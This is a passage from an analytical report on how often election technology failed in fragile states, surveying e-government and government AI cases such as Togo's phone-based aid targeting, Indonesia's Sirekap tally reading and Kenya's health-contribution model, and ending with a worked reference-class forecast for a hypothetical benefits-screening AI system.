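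Part of this improvement may be survivorship bias. A commission that gives up on a system after one bad election has no later use to count. The Dominican Republic, for instance, went back to paper straight after its machines failed. The later uses therefore come disproportionately from countries where the first attempt was at least tolerable. But survivorship cannot explain the improvement in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Iraq, where the systems failed the first time and later passed.

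The comparison also depends on what counts as a first use. Uganda's 2026 election, in which the system failed, is counted as a later use because the country had used biometric voting in two earlier elections, according to the defence-intelligence company Janes. But most of the 2026 system was new. Counting it as a first use would widen the gap, with failures in seven of ten first uses and two of 16 later uses.

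### Missing cases

The 50 cases are deployments that left enough evidence to judge, not a random sample from a complete register of purchases. Observers, courts and journalists produce more evidence when something goes wrong. Kenya, Honduras and Congo are also well known partly because their elections have been troubled.

A simple calculation shows how many missing successes it would take to change the picture. Adding *k* unreported successes to *X* failures in *n* cases gives a rate of *X*/(*n* + *k*). This is half the original rate when *k* = *n*, so halving a rate takes as many hidden successes as there are decided cases:

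| Rate | To become | Unreported successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, 43% | 22% | 23 |
| Delivery, 50% | 25% | 48 |
| Purpose, 33% | 17% | 24 |

It is quite possible that 48 systems succeeded without attracting attention, because the 50 cases cover only about 20 of the 120 presidential elections in Acheampong's dataset. Nearly all 120 elections used digital tools, and many of those not covered used more than one system.

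Missing cases are easier to count for voter rolls. Gelb and Diofasi report that 38 low- and middle-income countries had used biometrics to register voters by 2014. Eight of those are among the 50 cases, which leaves about 30 missing. If only five of the 30 failed on delivery, the overall failure rate for rolls would be 11 of 41, or 27 per cent, half the present figure.

Some of the missing rolls went well. Gelb and Diofasi report that Pakistan used its biometric identity system in 2012 to remove 15 million entries without verifiable identities, 13 million with invalid ones and nine million duplicates. Others went badly, such as Congo's in 2011. Cheeseman and colleagues cite an audit of that roll that found 700,000 multiple registrations, which officials said it was too late to remove.

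Selection bias is probably a smaller problem for the first polling-station devices. The 50 cases include Uganda and the three early African adopters that Gelb and Diofasi list, so early African successes are unlikely to be missing. Later successes could be missing, and International IDEA warns that its database may not track every change.

The bias can also run the other way. Cheeseman and colleagues argue that people champion the successes of election technology and overlook its failures. They point to Nigeria's 2015 election, which many hailed as a triumph despite the readers' poor record. Commissions and suppliers have good reason to publicise a smooth election and keep quiet about a bad one, and where observers are few, a failure may go unrecorded. It would take 48 unreported failures to raise the delivery rate from 50 to 75 per cent, and the same number of unreported successes to lower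 it from 50 to 25.

The true rates are probably lower than those in the table, because failures of election technology are hard to hide from voters, while systems that work get little coverage. But the evidence doesn't show how much lower. Adding more cases from news reports would increase this bias. Acheampong mentions that biometric kits failed at several Zimbabwean polling stations in 2018 and that officials turned to manual voting. Like the three cases left out of the count, this one came to notice only because the technology failed.

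### Other ways to code the same elections

Some verdicts depend on how one defines the system. Nigeria's card readers in 2015 count as a failure because 57 per cent of the voters in the electoral commission's own log had no fingerprint match, but the readers confirmed that people had brought valid cards. Commonwealth observers, quoted by Cheeseman and colleagues, considered the new voter cards a major factor in making the election more honest. Uganda's kits in 2026 count as a failure because most would not start, but commission sources cited by allAfrica blamed late access codes and insisted that the machines themselves were sound. Accepting both arguments would give eight technical failures in 23 cases, or 35 per cent.

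The failure rate also depends on how short interruptions are treated. The breakdown figures for Ghana in 2012 and Kenya in 2013 include devices that failed at some point during the day and may have recovered. In Congo in 2018, interruptions of a few minutes did not count as failures, because observers had recorded how long they lasted. Recoding Ghana and Kenya as unclear would apply a stricter standard of evidence and lower the technical failure rate to eight of 21, or 38 per cent. Raising the technical threshold from 90 to 95 per cent of sites would increase the rate to 11 of 20, or 55 per cent, because Congo's 2018 machines would count as a failure and three results systems would become unclear.

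The delivery rate is less sensitive to how cases are counted. It would be 54 per cent if the two borderline passes (Somaliland's 2016 roll and Nigeria's 2023 devices) counted as failures, 42 per cent if the four late rolls counted as passes, and 51 per cent if the three excluded cases were restored.

A larger objection is that counting the sites where technology failed can hide what happens to voters. In *When Nigeria's Election Technology Cannot Recognize the Voter*, Adisa (2026) points out that two findings from the June 2026 governorship election in the Nigerian state of Ekiti can both be true. One group of observers reported that the verification devices performed at 96 per cent across 246 polling units. Another, Yiaga Africa, used a statistical sample of 250 units and found that officers at 10 per cent of them had turned some voters away because of the devices.

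Ekiti would pass the technical test used here with a rate of 96 per cent, because a device still counts as working if it occasionally rejects a genuine voter. If a single wrongful refusal failed a site, the pass rate would be 90 per cent, exactly at the threshold. The Wilson interval for the share of units with refusals runs from 7 to 14 per cent, so even a good sample could not show whether Ekiti met the threshold under this stricter test. The number of people refused would be more informative than either pass rate. Under rules from 2022, officers marked each failed accreditation in the register, but Adisa found no published total for Ekiti.

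Cheeseman and colleagues consider thresholds arbitrary and don't use them. They ask whether elections improved meaningfully compared with the same country's earlier ones, and whether the technology was the reason. This approach takes account of local conditions. It would credit a commission that cut breakdowns from 55 to 15 per cent of stations, even though 15 per cent is still a clear technical failure by the 90 per cent standard. But someone has to judge the cause in every case, which makes it difficult for two people to produce the same count.

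### Comparison with other tallies

A limited search found no published tally of how often election technology worked. International IDEA's database records which states use each kind of equipment, but not whether the equipment worked. Gelb and Diofasi, who reviewed many of the same cases, found it hard to draw any general conclusion because the evidence was "heavily anecdotal and case-specific".

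The closest comparison is Acheampong's count of lawsuits, in which 68 per cent of presidential elections ended in court. That is higher than the 50 per cent delivery failure rate, but the two figures measure different things. Ghana's verification devices passed the delivery test for 2020, yet John Mahama challenged the election result in the Supreme Court, which unanimously dismissed the case. Kenya's 2022 results system passed all three tests, and that election also ended in court. In Honduras in 2021, the results system failed, but the main losing candidate conceded.

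## The record of AI and other digital systems in government

Elections are a small part of what governments computerise. The same countries have also bought software for payrolls, customs, taxes and welfare, and evaluators have rated far more of these projects than election systems. AI systems have a much shorter record, and few of the ones used in poorer countries have a measured error rate.

### An estimate from 2003

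Richard Heeks, who studies information technology in developing countries, is the source of a much-quoted failure rate for e-government projects there. In *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003), he argued that most of these projects fail totally or partially, and blamed the gap between a project's design and conditions on the ground. The late access codes for Uganda's voter kits in 2026 came from such a gap.

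*Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) quotes Heeks's breakdown as 35 per cent total failures, 50 per cent partial failures and 15 per cent successes. In a total failure, the government never put the system into use or abandoned it immediately. A partial failure missed its main goals or had significant undesirable effects. In a success, most of the groups involved reached their main goals without such effects. By these strict definitions, a payroll system that removed thousands of non-existent employees but paid teachers two months late would be a partial failure.

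The percentages are rough. Masiero, a later researcher in the field, notes that they rest on survey data, which depend on when and where they were collected. An earlier paper by Heeks, summarised by The Communication Initiative, found little hard evidence of how many projects fail. The projects also date from 2003 or before, when most people in these countries had no mobile phone. The estimate is useful as history, but not as a current failure rate.

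### World Bank ratings

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* gave similar figures: about 30 per cent total failures, 50 to 60 per cent partial failures and fewer than 20 per cent successes. It defined total failures as projects that governments abandoned before completion, and partial failures as projects that ran well over time and budget and achieved only a few of their objectives. The Bank described the evidence as limited. Its sources were surveys of officials, audit reports and country cases, which may overlap with the material Heeks used, so the agreement between the two is weak confirmation.

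The World Bank's ratings of projects it funded are more systematic. According to its paper *Has e-government improved governance?*, the Bank rated almost a third of roughly 530 e-government projects over twenty years as unsatisfactory, a worse record than for its typical project. With so many projects, the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The main weakness is that the Bank evaluated its own projects. The projects did better in countries with stronger institutions, even after the analysts allowed for national income.

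Much of the difference between the one-third figure and Heeks's 85 per cent probably comes from different definitions of failure. A Bank rating depends mainly on how far a project met its objectives. A tax system that was delivered two years late and met half its objectives might still get a passing rating from the Bank, but could count as a partial failure in the *World Development Report*.

The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's newest ratings cover all the Bank's lending, not only digital projects. The group rated 74 per cent of projects in fragile and conflict-affected states moderately satisfactory or better in the 2020–25 financial years, compared with 82 per cent elsewhere. The gap grew from five points in 2015–19 to eight, but it is far smaller than the gap in delivery failures between election systems in fragile and less fragile states. One possible reason is that a road or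 payroll project has years to recover from a bad start, while an election system has to work on a fixed date.

| Source | Projects | What counts as failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heeks | E-government in developing countries | Total: never used, or abandoned at once. Partial: missed main goals or did significant harm | 35% total, 50% partial |
| *World Development Report 2016* | Public-sector digital projects | Total: abandoned before completion. Partial: large overruns and few objectives met | About 30% total, 50–60% partial |
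| World Bank | About 530 e-government projects it funded | Outcome rated unsatisfactory | Almost a third |
| World Bank Independent Evaluation Group | All Bank lending in fragile states, 2020–25 | Rated below moderately satisfactory | 26% |

Researchers should be able to calculate a current failure rate for digital projects alone from the World Bank's *Digital Governance / GovTech Projects Database*. The November 2025 version lists 1,499 projects in 149 countries and includes outcome ratings for completed work, but the catalogue entry gives no overall failure rate. Nzuza and Siebörger (2025), in *Success and failure of ICT for economic development (ICT4EcD) projects*, reviewed research on a wider group of digital projects and concluded that they still fail more often than they succeed, and that this has changed little over time.

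Failure rates like these are easy to misquote. LIRNEasia's *How evaluations get reported* (2012), from an Asian think tank, describes a conference speaker who claimed that evaluators had labelled 80 per cent of the Bank's $4.2 billion of technology spending a failure. But in the passage at issue, the evaluators were criticising targeted efforts to extend access beyond what was commercially viable. The 70 per cent figure that Vota discusses in *A Great Success* also covers only projects to widen internet access.

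### What completed systems achieved

A government can finish a digital system without getting the benefit it wanted. The *World Development Report* examined 75 countries that introduced electronic tax filing between 2005 and 2014. On average, the time businesses needed to prepare and pay their taxes fell by about 25 per cent in five years. It fell from 432 hours to 202 in Kenya but rose in Uganda, because the electronic forms there were more complicated than the paper ones and taxpayers had to submit both. Uganda's system would therefore pass the delivery test used for elections but fail the purpose test.

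Nairobi's water company had a better result with a system for tracking complaints. Complaints rose from about 400 a month to about 3,000 after the system started in 2013, and the share that the company resolved rose from 46 to 94 per cent. Customers had a good reason to report a dry tap, and it was obvious who had to fix it.

Corruption has been harder to reduce. In a group of European and Central Asian countries, firms were on average no less likely to face requests for bribes after governments moved procurement online. The *World Development Report* concludes that digital systems help most with problems caused by poor information, and less where officials profit from the existing system. The election experiments in Brazil and Azerbaijan fit this conclusion.

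### Choosing who gets cash aid in Togo

When the pandemic shut down much of Togo's economy in 2020, the government had no register showing which households were poor. It started an emergency cash programme, Novissi, around the capital and then extended it to the countryside with the charity GiveDirectly.

*Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) describes how the rural programme worked. The government picked the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons (small districts). Applicants registered with a SIM card, and a machine-learning model used the card's past activity to predict how much each applicant consumed per day. The model had learned from survey answers which patterns of phone use go with poverty. According to *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), operators' records of this kind include when people used mobile data and how much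 money they sent by phone.

*Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) counts 485,977 SIM cards registered for the cash transfer programme between November 2020 and August 2021. Applicants also had to give their voter identity number, so the programme depended on the voter roll to tell people apart. Those who qualified received five monthly payments on their phones.

*Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of such methods, compares the model with the simpler option of paying everyone in the poorest areas. Its measure, the AUC, is here the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen poor person as poorer than a randomly chosen better-off person. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. The phone model scored 0.70, so it put three in ten such pairs in the wrong order. Choosing by prefecture (a larger district) scored 0.64, and choosing by canton scored 0.59.

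The model's exclusion errors, meaning poor people it left out, were 4 to 21 per cent lower than those of the geographic methods. If the geographic methods had missed 50 of every 100 people who should have received aid, the model would have missed about 40 to 48. Emily Aiken and colleagues, who developed the approach, also reported in *Nature* in 2022 that the model's exclusion errors were 9 to 35 per cent higher than those of methods that rely on a complete register of households. Togo had no such register, so the government could not have used those methods at the time.

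The model was more accurate in some regions than others, and people without a SIM card could not apply. The error rates come from comparing the model's output with survey answers, so they do not show whether people who were wrongly left out could get the decision changed. An appeal would have been difficult, because an applicant cannot easily prove that her phone records make her look richer than she is. The phone-based payments ended in 2021 with the emergency programme. Aid organisations have also used phone records to choose recipients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

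*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) tested the same idea on old data from Afghanistan, matching phone records to a household survey from a government programme for the very poorest. Among households with phones, a model using the phone records was nearly as accurate at finding the programme's beneficiaries as the usual measures of what people own or consume. Nobody received or lost aid because of the test. Accuracy was measured against the programme's own selection, so the model's score did not improve when it identified a poor household that the programme had missed.

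### Reading tally sheets in Indonesia, 2024

Indonesia is outside the OECD's fragile groups, but its 2024 election used AI on an unusually large scale. Officials count ballots by hand and add up the results at six levels, from the polling station to the national commission, which takes weeks, according to an article carried by the Asia Pacific Solidarity Network (2024). To show results sooner, the election commission introduced an app called Sirekap for the vote of 14 February. Officers photographed each station's results form, and software turned the handwriting into figures for a public website, though the hand count remained the legal result.

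By the next day, the website was showing impossible totals. At one station the three presidential candidates had 112, 84 and 17 votes, but the website showed 222, 884 and 817, according to another article from the Asia Pacific Solidarity Network. The website's figures add up to 1,923 votes, but only 213 people had cast valid votes there. In two of the three figures, the software may have read a mark in an empty hundreds box as an 8. A rule rejecting totals larger than the number of registered voters would have caught the mistake. In Antara's *KPU klaim salah input Sirekap karena kesalahan manusia dan sistem*, a commissioner admitted that the software sometimes misread a 3 as an 8 or a 2 as a 7.

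The best figure for accuracy comes from the commission's own expert witness, Marsudi, in *IT Expert Reveals Three Sources of Sirekap Issues* (Indonesia's Constitutional Court, 2024). He said the software was 99 per cent accurate in theory but at most 93 per cent in practice, because handwriting and officers' phone cameras varied across 822,000 polling stations. It is unclear whether he meant 93 per cent of totals or of single digits. If he meant totals, the chance of reading all three candidates' totals correctly was 0.93³, or 80 per cent, so a fifth of stations would have had an error. If he meant digits, and every total had three, the chance was 0.93⁹, or 52 per cent, so nearly half would have had one.

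Independent monitors found fewer errors than that. Rumah Pemilu's *JagaSuara 2024 Finds Sirekap Counting Errors in 19 Thousand TPS* reports that volunteers found wrong presidential figures at about 19,000 polling stations, 2.3 per cent of the total. This is a minimum, since the volunteers may not have checked every station and staff may have already fixed some errors. All the candidates had inflated totals, which suggests faulty software rather than a plan to help one of them.

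Commission staff in district and city offices could correct the figures by hand, but the website kept showing older results while they did so, as the commission acknowledged in The Jakarta Post's *Sirekap data delayed for synchronization, KPU says* (2024). When the monitors reported in early April, staff had corrected the figures for 3,075 of the stations on the monitors' list but not for the other 16,095. The corrected errors were mostly the extreme ones. In Rumah Pemilu's *Sirekap’s Evaluation and Recommendations for the 2024 Regional Elections*, a specialist from International IDEA called the system "still far from expectations", but the commission used it again in the regional elections that November.

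In Indonesia, the errors damaged trust in the count but did not change it. In Honduras in 2025, correcting errors made by similar software delayed the result by weeks.

### Finding under-age voters in Guinea and Congo

Before its 2020 elections, Guinea's electoral commission looked for under-age voters, whom deduplication misses, using software from the Slovak company Innovatrics that estimates a person's age from a photograph. Biometric Update's *Guinea updates voter roll with Innovatrics biometrics in just six months* reports that the software found 60,000 under-age people on a roll of several million. The software flagged suspicious photographs for rechecking, and the commission removed ineligible people from the voter list but kept their records so it could restore anyone removed by mistake.

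According to Innovatrics, the software's output is called a "minor score", and the commission can adjust the score at which it treats someone as a child. As with fingerprint matching, changing this threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. Suppose a roll contains 100,000 minors and 500,000 adults aged 18 to 20. If the software flags 60 per cent of the minors and 10 per cent of the young adults, it lists 110,000 people, 50,000 of whom are entitled to vote. The number of people flagged is therefore a poor measure of accuracy unless somebody checks their real ages, which is difficult where many people have no birth certificate.

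Neither the company nor the commission appears to have published an error rate. Biometric Update's *Biometrics building trust in African elections, laws must do their part* calls the technique "novel and maturing" and paraphrases a member of the commission as saying that the software had caught under-age voters "with some success". NIST, the American government's standards institute, independently tested a newer version of the company's software in *innovatrics_003* (2026), using pictures that include US visa photographs and police mugshots. The results may not hold for a clerk's hurried photographs of Guinean voters.

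Innovatrics also points out that experts from the West African bloc ECOWAS successfully audited the system. But in March 2020 ECOWAS experts recommended removing about 2.4 million names that lacked supporting documents, forty times the number of minors the software reportedly found. The government postponed the legislative election by three weeks because of the dispute over the roll. Age estimation may have worked well but made little difference to the roll's main problem. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometrics remove 200,000 ineligible voters from electoral rolls in Guinea* reports that Guinea used the system again for the presidential election later that year.

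The evidence from Congo is even weaker. In Biometric Update's *Neurotechnology identifies more than 6 million duplicate or inaccurate DRC voter records*, the company that processed the 2018 roll of 46.5 million people reports finding 5.3 million duplicates and more than 900,000 people below voting age. The company may have identified the minors from their recorded dates of birth rather than by estimating their ages from their faces.

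Neurotechnology adds that human operators reviewed the records and confirmed the results. The whole project took less than two months. At 30 seconds for each of 6.2 million records, the review would have required more than 100 people working eight hours a day for 60 days. That is possible, but a quicker or partial review would have protected the voters concerned much less.

### Tax audits in Senegal and clinics in Kenya

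*Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Pierre Bachas, Anne Brockmeyer and colleagues, describes one of the few large experiments that compare an algorithm directly with officials. In Senegal's annual tax audit programme, inspectors chose half of the firms, and a scoring formula based on tax records chose the other half. Inspectors were less likely to carry out the audits the formula had chosen, and those audits uncovered much less evasion. The formula used fixed rules, but the researchers estimated that machine learning would have improved on it only moderately. The inspectors seem to have known things about local firms that were missing from the data.

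An AI system did better in Kenya, though in private clinics rather than a government service. Penda Health, a company in Nairobi, gave some of its clinicians a tool built on an OpenAI model that checked their notes during visits and warned of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Robert Korom and colleagues, covers almost 40,000 visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. Clinicians made every decision and could ignore the warnings. Penda and OpenAI ran the study, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

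### Too few cases for a base rate

| System | Kind of use | Who measured it | Main result | Who could correct errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Togo, phone data | Emergency aid in 100 cantons | Researchers who developed it | 4–21% fewer exclusion errors than choosing by area | Not measured |
| Afghanistan, phone data | Test on old data | Researchers | Nearly as accurate as usual measures, for households with phones | Not applicable |
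| Indonesia, tally sheets | National | Commission's expert and independent monitors | At most 93% accuracy; errors at 19,000 stations or more | District and city staff |
| Guinea, age estimation | National | Vendor | 60,000 people flagged, no error rate | Commission staff |
| Congo, under-age voters | National | Vendor | Over 900,000 people flagged, no error rate | Human reviewers |
| Senegal, tax audits | National experiment | Researchers | Found less evasion than inspectors' choices | Tax inspectors |
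| Kenya, clinic advice | Private clinics | Operator and vendor | 16% fewer diagnostic errors | Clinicians |

These systems are too few and too different to give a failure rate for AI in government. The Afghan model never went into service, the clinics were private, and the vendors' figures for Guinea and Congo include no error rate. That leaves Togo, Indonesia and Senegal, plus Honduras in 2025. Three of those four disappointed, which is compatible with an underlying failure rate anywhere between 30 and 95 per cent. Even that range is doubtful, because Indonesia's and Honduras's systems attracted attention through their errors.

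The four verdicts also rest on different comparisons. Togo's model ranked many people in the wrong order but counts as a success because the realistic alternative was worse. Nobody measured how many figures Indonesian clerks would have mistyped entering 822,000 forms by hand, so Sirekap might look better or even worse if judged the same way.

A usable base rate would require a complete list of such systems and governments willing to record the results. Most governments have trouble recording results even for ordinary software. The World Bank's *WB GTMI 2025 Launch Event Presentation*, which covers 197 economies, reports that most struggle to monitor whether people use their digital services, and that core government systems have suffered setbacks in some fragile states.

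## Using the failure rates to forecast AI deployments

Without a usable failure rate for government AI, forecasters have to borrow one from something similar. Election technology is one candidate. How useful its rates are depends on why the election systems failed and how well borrowed rates predict failures in general.

### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once joined a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed they needed another 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. They carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

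Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells this story to contrast two ways of forecasting. The team made their first guesses from the inside view, reasoning from the plan, the people and the obstacles they could foresee. For the second answer, the expert took the outside view, ignoring those details and looking at how similar projects had turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

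Reference-class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Flyvbjerg describes three steps: choose a class of similar past projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) explains that the forecaster starts by assuming the new project will do no better or worse than the old ones. The forecaster can then adjust for what is different about it.

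Flyvbjerg expects the method to help most when a project is new to the organisation but uses familiar technology. He concedes that the right reference class is harder to choose when the technology itself is new. This difficulty applies to a ministry's first AI system, which is new to the ministry and also uses new technology.

### How accurate such forecasts are

The best-known test of reference-class forecasting comes from British transport. In 2003 the government made the method compulsory for large projects, so planners had to raise their cost estimates in line with past overruns. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found that the average overrun fell from 38 per cent to 5 per cent. Larger budgets are easier to keep to, though, and the two figures are not fully comparable, because the first covers 50 public projects of various kinds and the second covers 39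 transport projects.

Park's comparison of Britain with the United States, which did not use the method, is more informative. British budgets were supposed to be large enough for 50 per cent of projects, and 62 per cent stayed within them. American budgets were supposed to be large enough for 70 per cent, but only 53 per cent stayed within them. The method corrected British budgets on average, but individual projects still ranged from 58 per cent under budget to 176 per cent over. Park also left out cancelled projects, which a forecaster of failure most needs to know about.

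*Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviewed 61 articles and found generally positive but mixed results for the method. In one study it cites, the method outperformed the alternatives only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Nearly all the evidence concerns construction costs, so it is of little help in predicting whether software will work.

Forecasting tournaments cover a wider range of questions. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, analysed people's written explanations for their forecasts of world events. The most accurate forecasters referred to comparison classes more often. This is a correlation, and good forecasters also do other things well. Karvetski and colleagues add that a shrewd insight into an unusual case sometimes beats a crude comparison.

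The evidence for language models is similar. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found that models forecast somewhat better when told to start from a base rate, and worse when told to update it by explicit Bayesian steps. Formal arithmetic therefore does not guarantee a better forecast, although most prompts made little difference and the models were older than today's.

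### The reference-class problem

A benefits ministry's AI project belongs to many classes of project, and the forecast depends on which class is used. It is a first attempt at a new technology in a fragile state, a government software project, and a system for deciding who is poor. The election systems in fragile states failed the delivery test in 64 per cent of cases, while the World Bank rated almost a third of its e-government projects unsatisfactory.

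Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief, although many philosophers treat it as a problem only for those who define probability as a frequency. A forecaster therefore can't avoid it by calling the number a personal judgement, because that judgement still depends on which past cases seemed relevant.

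Narrowing the reference class does not solve the problem either, because a closer match means a smaller sample. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study of 52 projects that found this trade-off. Where no true precedent exists, as with fusion power plants, some researchers use other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Using election technology to forecast AI deployments is the same kind of substitution.

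### The argument from election technology to AI

The argument for making that substitution has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Election technology and government AI share buyers, infrastructure, procurement and incentives.
2. Those shared factors caused much of the failure in elections.
3. So the election failure rates are informative about government AI.

Kenya offers some support for the first premise. In 2024 its new Social Health Authority began using a machine-learning model to set health insurance contributions for people without a formal salary. The model was part of a digital system that a consortium of companies supplied for more than 100 billion shillings (about 668 million euros), according to Lighthouse Reports. Shortly before the launch, consultants told the authority that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues,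 who investigated the system with Lighthouse Reports, write that the consultants considered it essentially unfixable and that the government launched it anyway. Election technology projects have also had large contracts followed by late, unwelcome test results.

The first premise holds better for infrastructure and procurement than for staff and incentives. An electoral commission hires tens of thousands of temporary staff and uses its equipment for one day every few years, whereas a benefits office has permanent staff who use the same system every day and can learn its faults. While a ruling party may gain from a broken fingerprint reader, a ministry has no obvious reason to want its own software to crash. But it may have a reason to tolerate wrongful refusals of benefits, because they save money.

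The second premise rests mainly on case studies. Investigators of failures usually find a late contract or poor training, but they seldom check how many successful projects had the same problems. The Philippines was still repairing its scanners days before its 2010 election, yet the scanners passed all three tests. The gap between fragile and less fragile states is better evidence that shared conditions matter, although it comes from few countries. Some causes of failure were also specific to elections. Most of the failed voter rolls failed only because they were late, whereas a benefits system that starts two months late may harm nobody.

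The conclusion also depends on AI leaving the old causes of failure in place, but AI clearly removes some of them. Models in late 2026 are far more capable than the software in almost all the election systems. They can read handwriting that the Honduran software could not read in 2025, find bugs before a launch, connect incompatible databases and answer a clerk's questions in plain language. A ministry that once depended on a foreign supplier for every correction might now make many of them itself.

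A more capable model still needs electricity, a connection, someone with permission to log in, and data that contain the answer. Kenya's system uses 43 facts about a household, such as its roofing material and whether it owns a radio, to predict its consumption. Lighthouse Reports rebuilt the model from the same survey data and found that it explained 46 per cent of the variation in consumption among rural households. The authority did not release the exact weights, so the rebuilt model may differ slightly from the official one.

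This kind of model pulls predictions towards the average. If *R*² is the share of variation explained, a household *d* standard deviations below average will, on average, get a prediction only *R*² × *d* standard deviations below. A rural household two standard deviations below average would be placed 0.46 × 2, or 0.92, standard deviations below. The system would treat a very poor family as moderately poor and charge it too much. Kenya's model is a simple linear regression, and a more advanced model might extract a little more from the same answers, but no model can recover differences in income that are unrelated to the things families are asked about, such as their roof and radio.

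More capable AI also doesn't change what officials want. A ministry that ignores warnings may ignore a better model's warnings too. The election failure rates are therefore probably too high for forecasting software failures, and more relevant to failures of data, staffing and management.

### Fixed dates, pilots and hidden errors

Several differences between elections and office work also change the odds of failure:

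| Feature | Election system | Benefits system | Odds of failure in the benefits system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | One fixed day | Usually movable | Lower |
| First use | All polling stations at once | Can begin in a few offices | Lower |
| Staff | Mostly temporary | Mostly permanent | Lower |
| Correction | Hours to fix a fault | Weeks or months | Lower |
| Scrutiny | Parties, observers and journalists | Individual claimants and occasional auditors | Higher for hidden errors |
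| Changing conditions | New kits or rules every few years | Incomes, rules and data change constantly | Higher over time |

Most of these differences favour the office system, as long as the ministry uses them. For example, a pilot in ten offices is of little use if the minister has already announced a national launch date.

The main disadvantage of AI deployments, compared with election technology, is that they lack organised opponents watching for failures. When an election results website stops, two parties and the press notice within minutes. A claimant who is wrongly refused usually sees only her own case and may assume that the rules exclude her, so errors can continue for years in a system that seems to be running well.

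This happened in South Africa, which is outside the OECD's fragile groups. Its Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand (about 23 dollars) a month to people with no income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that software checked applicants' bank accounts and government records, and that rules passed in April 2022 made the software's result final in many cases. Any bank deposit could count as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. People could apply and appeal only online.

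The grant reached 16 million people at first but only 5.6 million by 2022. The government put the target group at about 18.3 million. The rules changed along with the software, and the government cut the grant's budget by billions of rand, so the fall does not measure the software's error rate. The High Court declared several of the rules unconstitutional in January 2025, almost three years after they took effect. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in August 2026.

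Kenya's errors came to light sooner, but only because journalists looked for them. The authority released the model's variables after the Ombudsman intervened. Lighthouse Reports tested a rebuilt version of the model on survey households whose consumption was known, and found that it overestimated consumption for 80 per cent of the poorest group and underestimated it for more than 60 per cent of the wealthiest. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes a woman who had struggled to pay while pregnant. She used the automated appeal line, which turned her down without giving a reason. The authority maintains that the model is designed to ensure fairness and sustainable health funding, Bosire reports in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*.

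Correcting a system is also hard. When Lighthouse Reports tested the consultants' proposed changes, the share of low-income households placed in the right band fell from 54 to 47 per cent. An office system can be revised every month, but somebody has to measure its errors against real households to know whether a revision has improved it.

### A forecast for one ministry

Suppose a ministry in a fragile state signs a contract in January 2027 for an AI system to screen benefit claims. The system will read each application, compare it with government records and recommend approval, refusal or further review. The ministry wants all 200 district offices to use it by the end of the year, and its stated aim is to make fewer wrong decisions.

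"Will it work?" is too vague to check later, so each of the three tests needs its own question:

| Test | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | In January 2028, will at least 90 per cent of the offices that have the system get a recommendation within one working day for most of their claims? | System log, compared with each office's own count of claims |
| Delivery | Will all 200 offices be using the system by 31 December 2027, with no suspension, and no more than 10 per cent of claims going back to paper, before 31 March 2028? | Ministry orders, court rulings and office records |
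| Purpose | Will independent reviewers find a smaller share of wrong decisions in the first half of 2028 than in the first half of 2027? | 1,000 random claims from each period, including refusals |

Reviewers need the office's own count because a log omits claims that never entered the system. To answer the purpose question, they also need a measurement from before the launch, which almost no electoral commission had. With 1,000 claims in each sample, they could detect a fall in wrong decisions from 20 to 15 per cent, because the margin of error on that fall would be about three percentage points. If the system never starts, the second and third answers are "no" and the first stays undecided.

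The starting rates come from the election cases, counting only fragile states for delivery. The forecaster then adjusts for three facts about the project:

- A three-month pilot in ten offices met its targets.
- In a full rehearsal two months before the launch, only 80 per cent of offices could process a day's claims.
- Staff have a written paper procedure and have practised it.

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to combine these facts with a starting failure rate. The forecaster first converts the rate, *p*, into odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each fact. The ratio is the chance of seeing that fact in a project that will fail, divided by the chance of seeing it in one that will succeed. If 60 per cent of failing projects and 30 per cent of successful ones have a rehearsal this poor, the ratio is 2 and the odds of failure double.

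Nobody appears to have measured these ratios for government AI, so the ones below are judgements:

| | Technical | Delivery | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting failure rate | 43% | 64% | 33% |
| Starting odds | 0.77 | 1.78 | 0.50 |
| Successful pilot | × 0.6 | × 0.7 | × 0.8 |
| Poor rehearsal | × 2 | × 2 | × 1.2 |
| Practised paper procedure | × 1 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Final odds | 0.92 | 2.49 | 0.34 |
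| **Chance of failure** | **48%** | **71%** | **25%** |
| Range | 30–67% | 44–89% | 13–43% |

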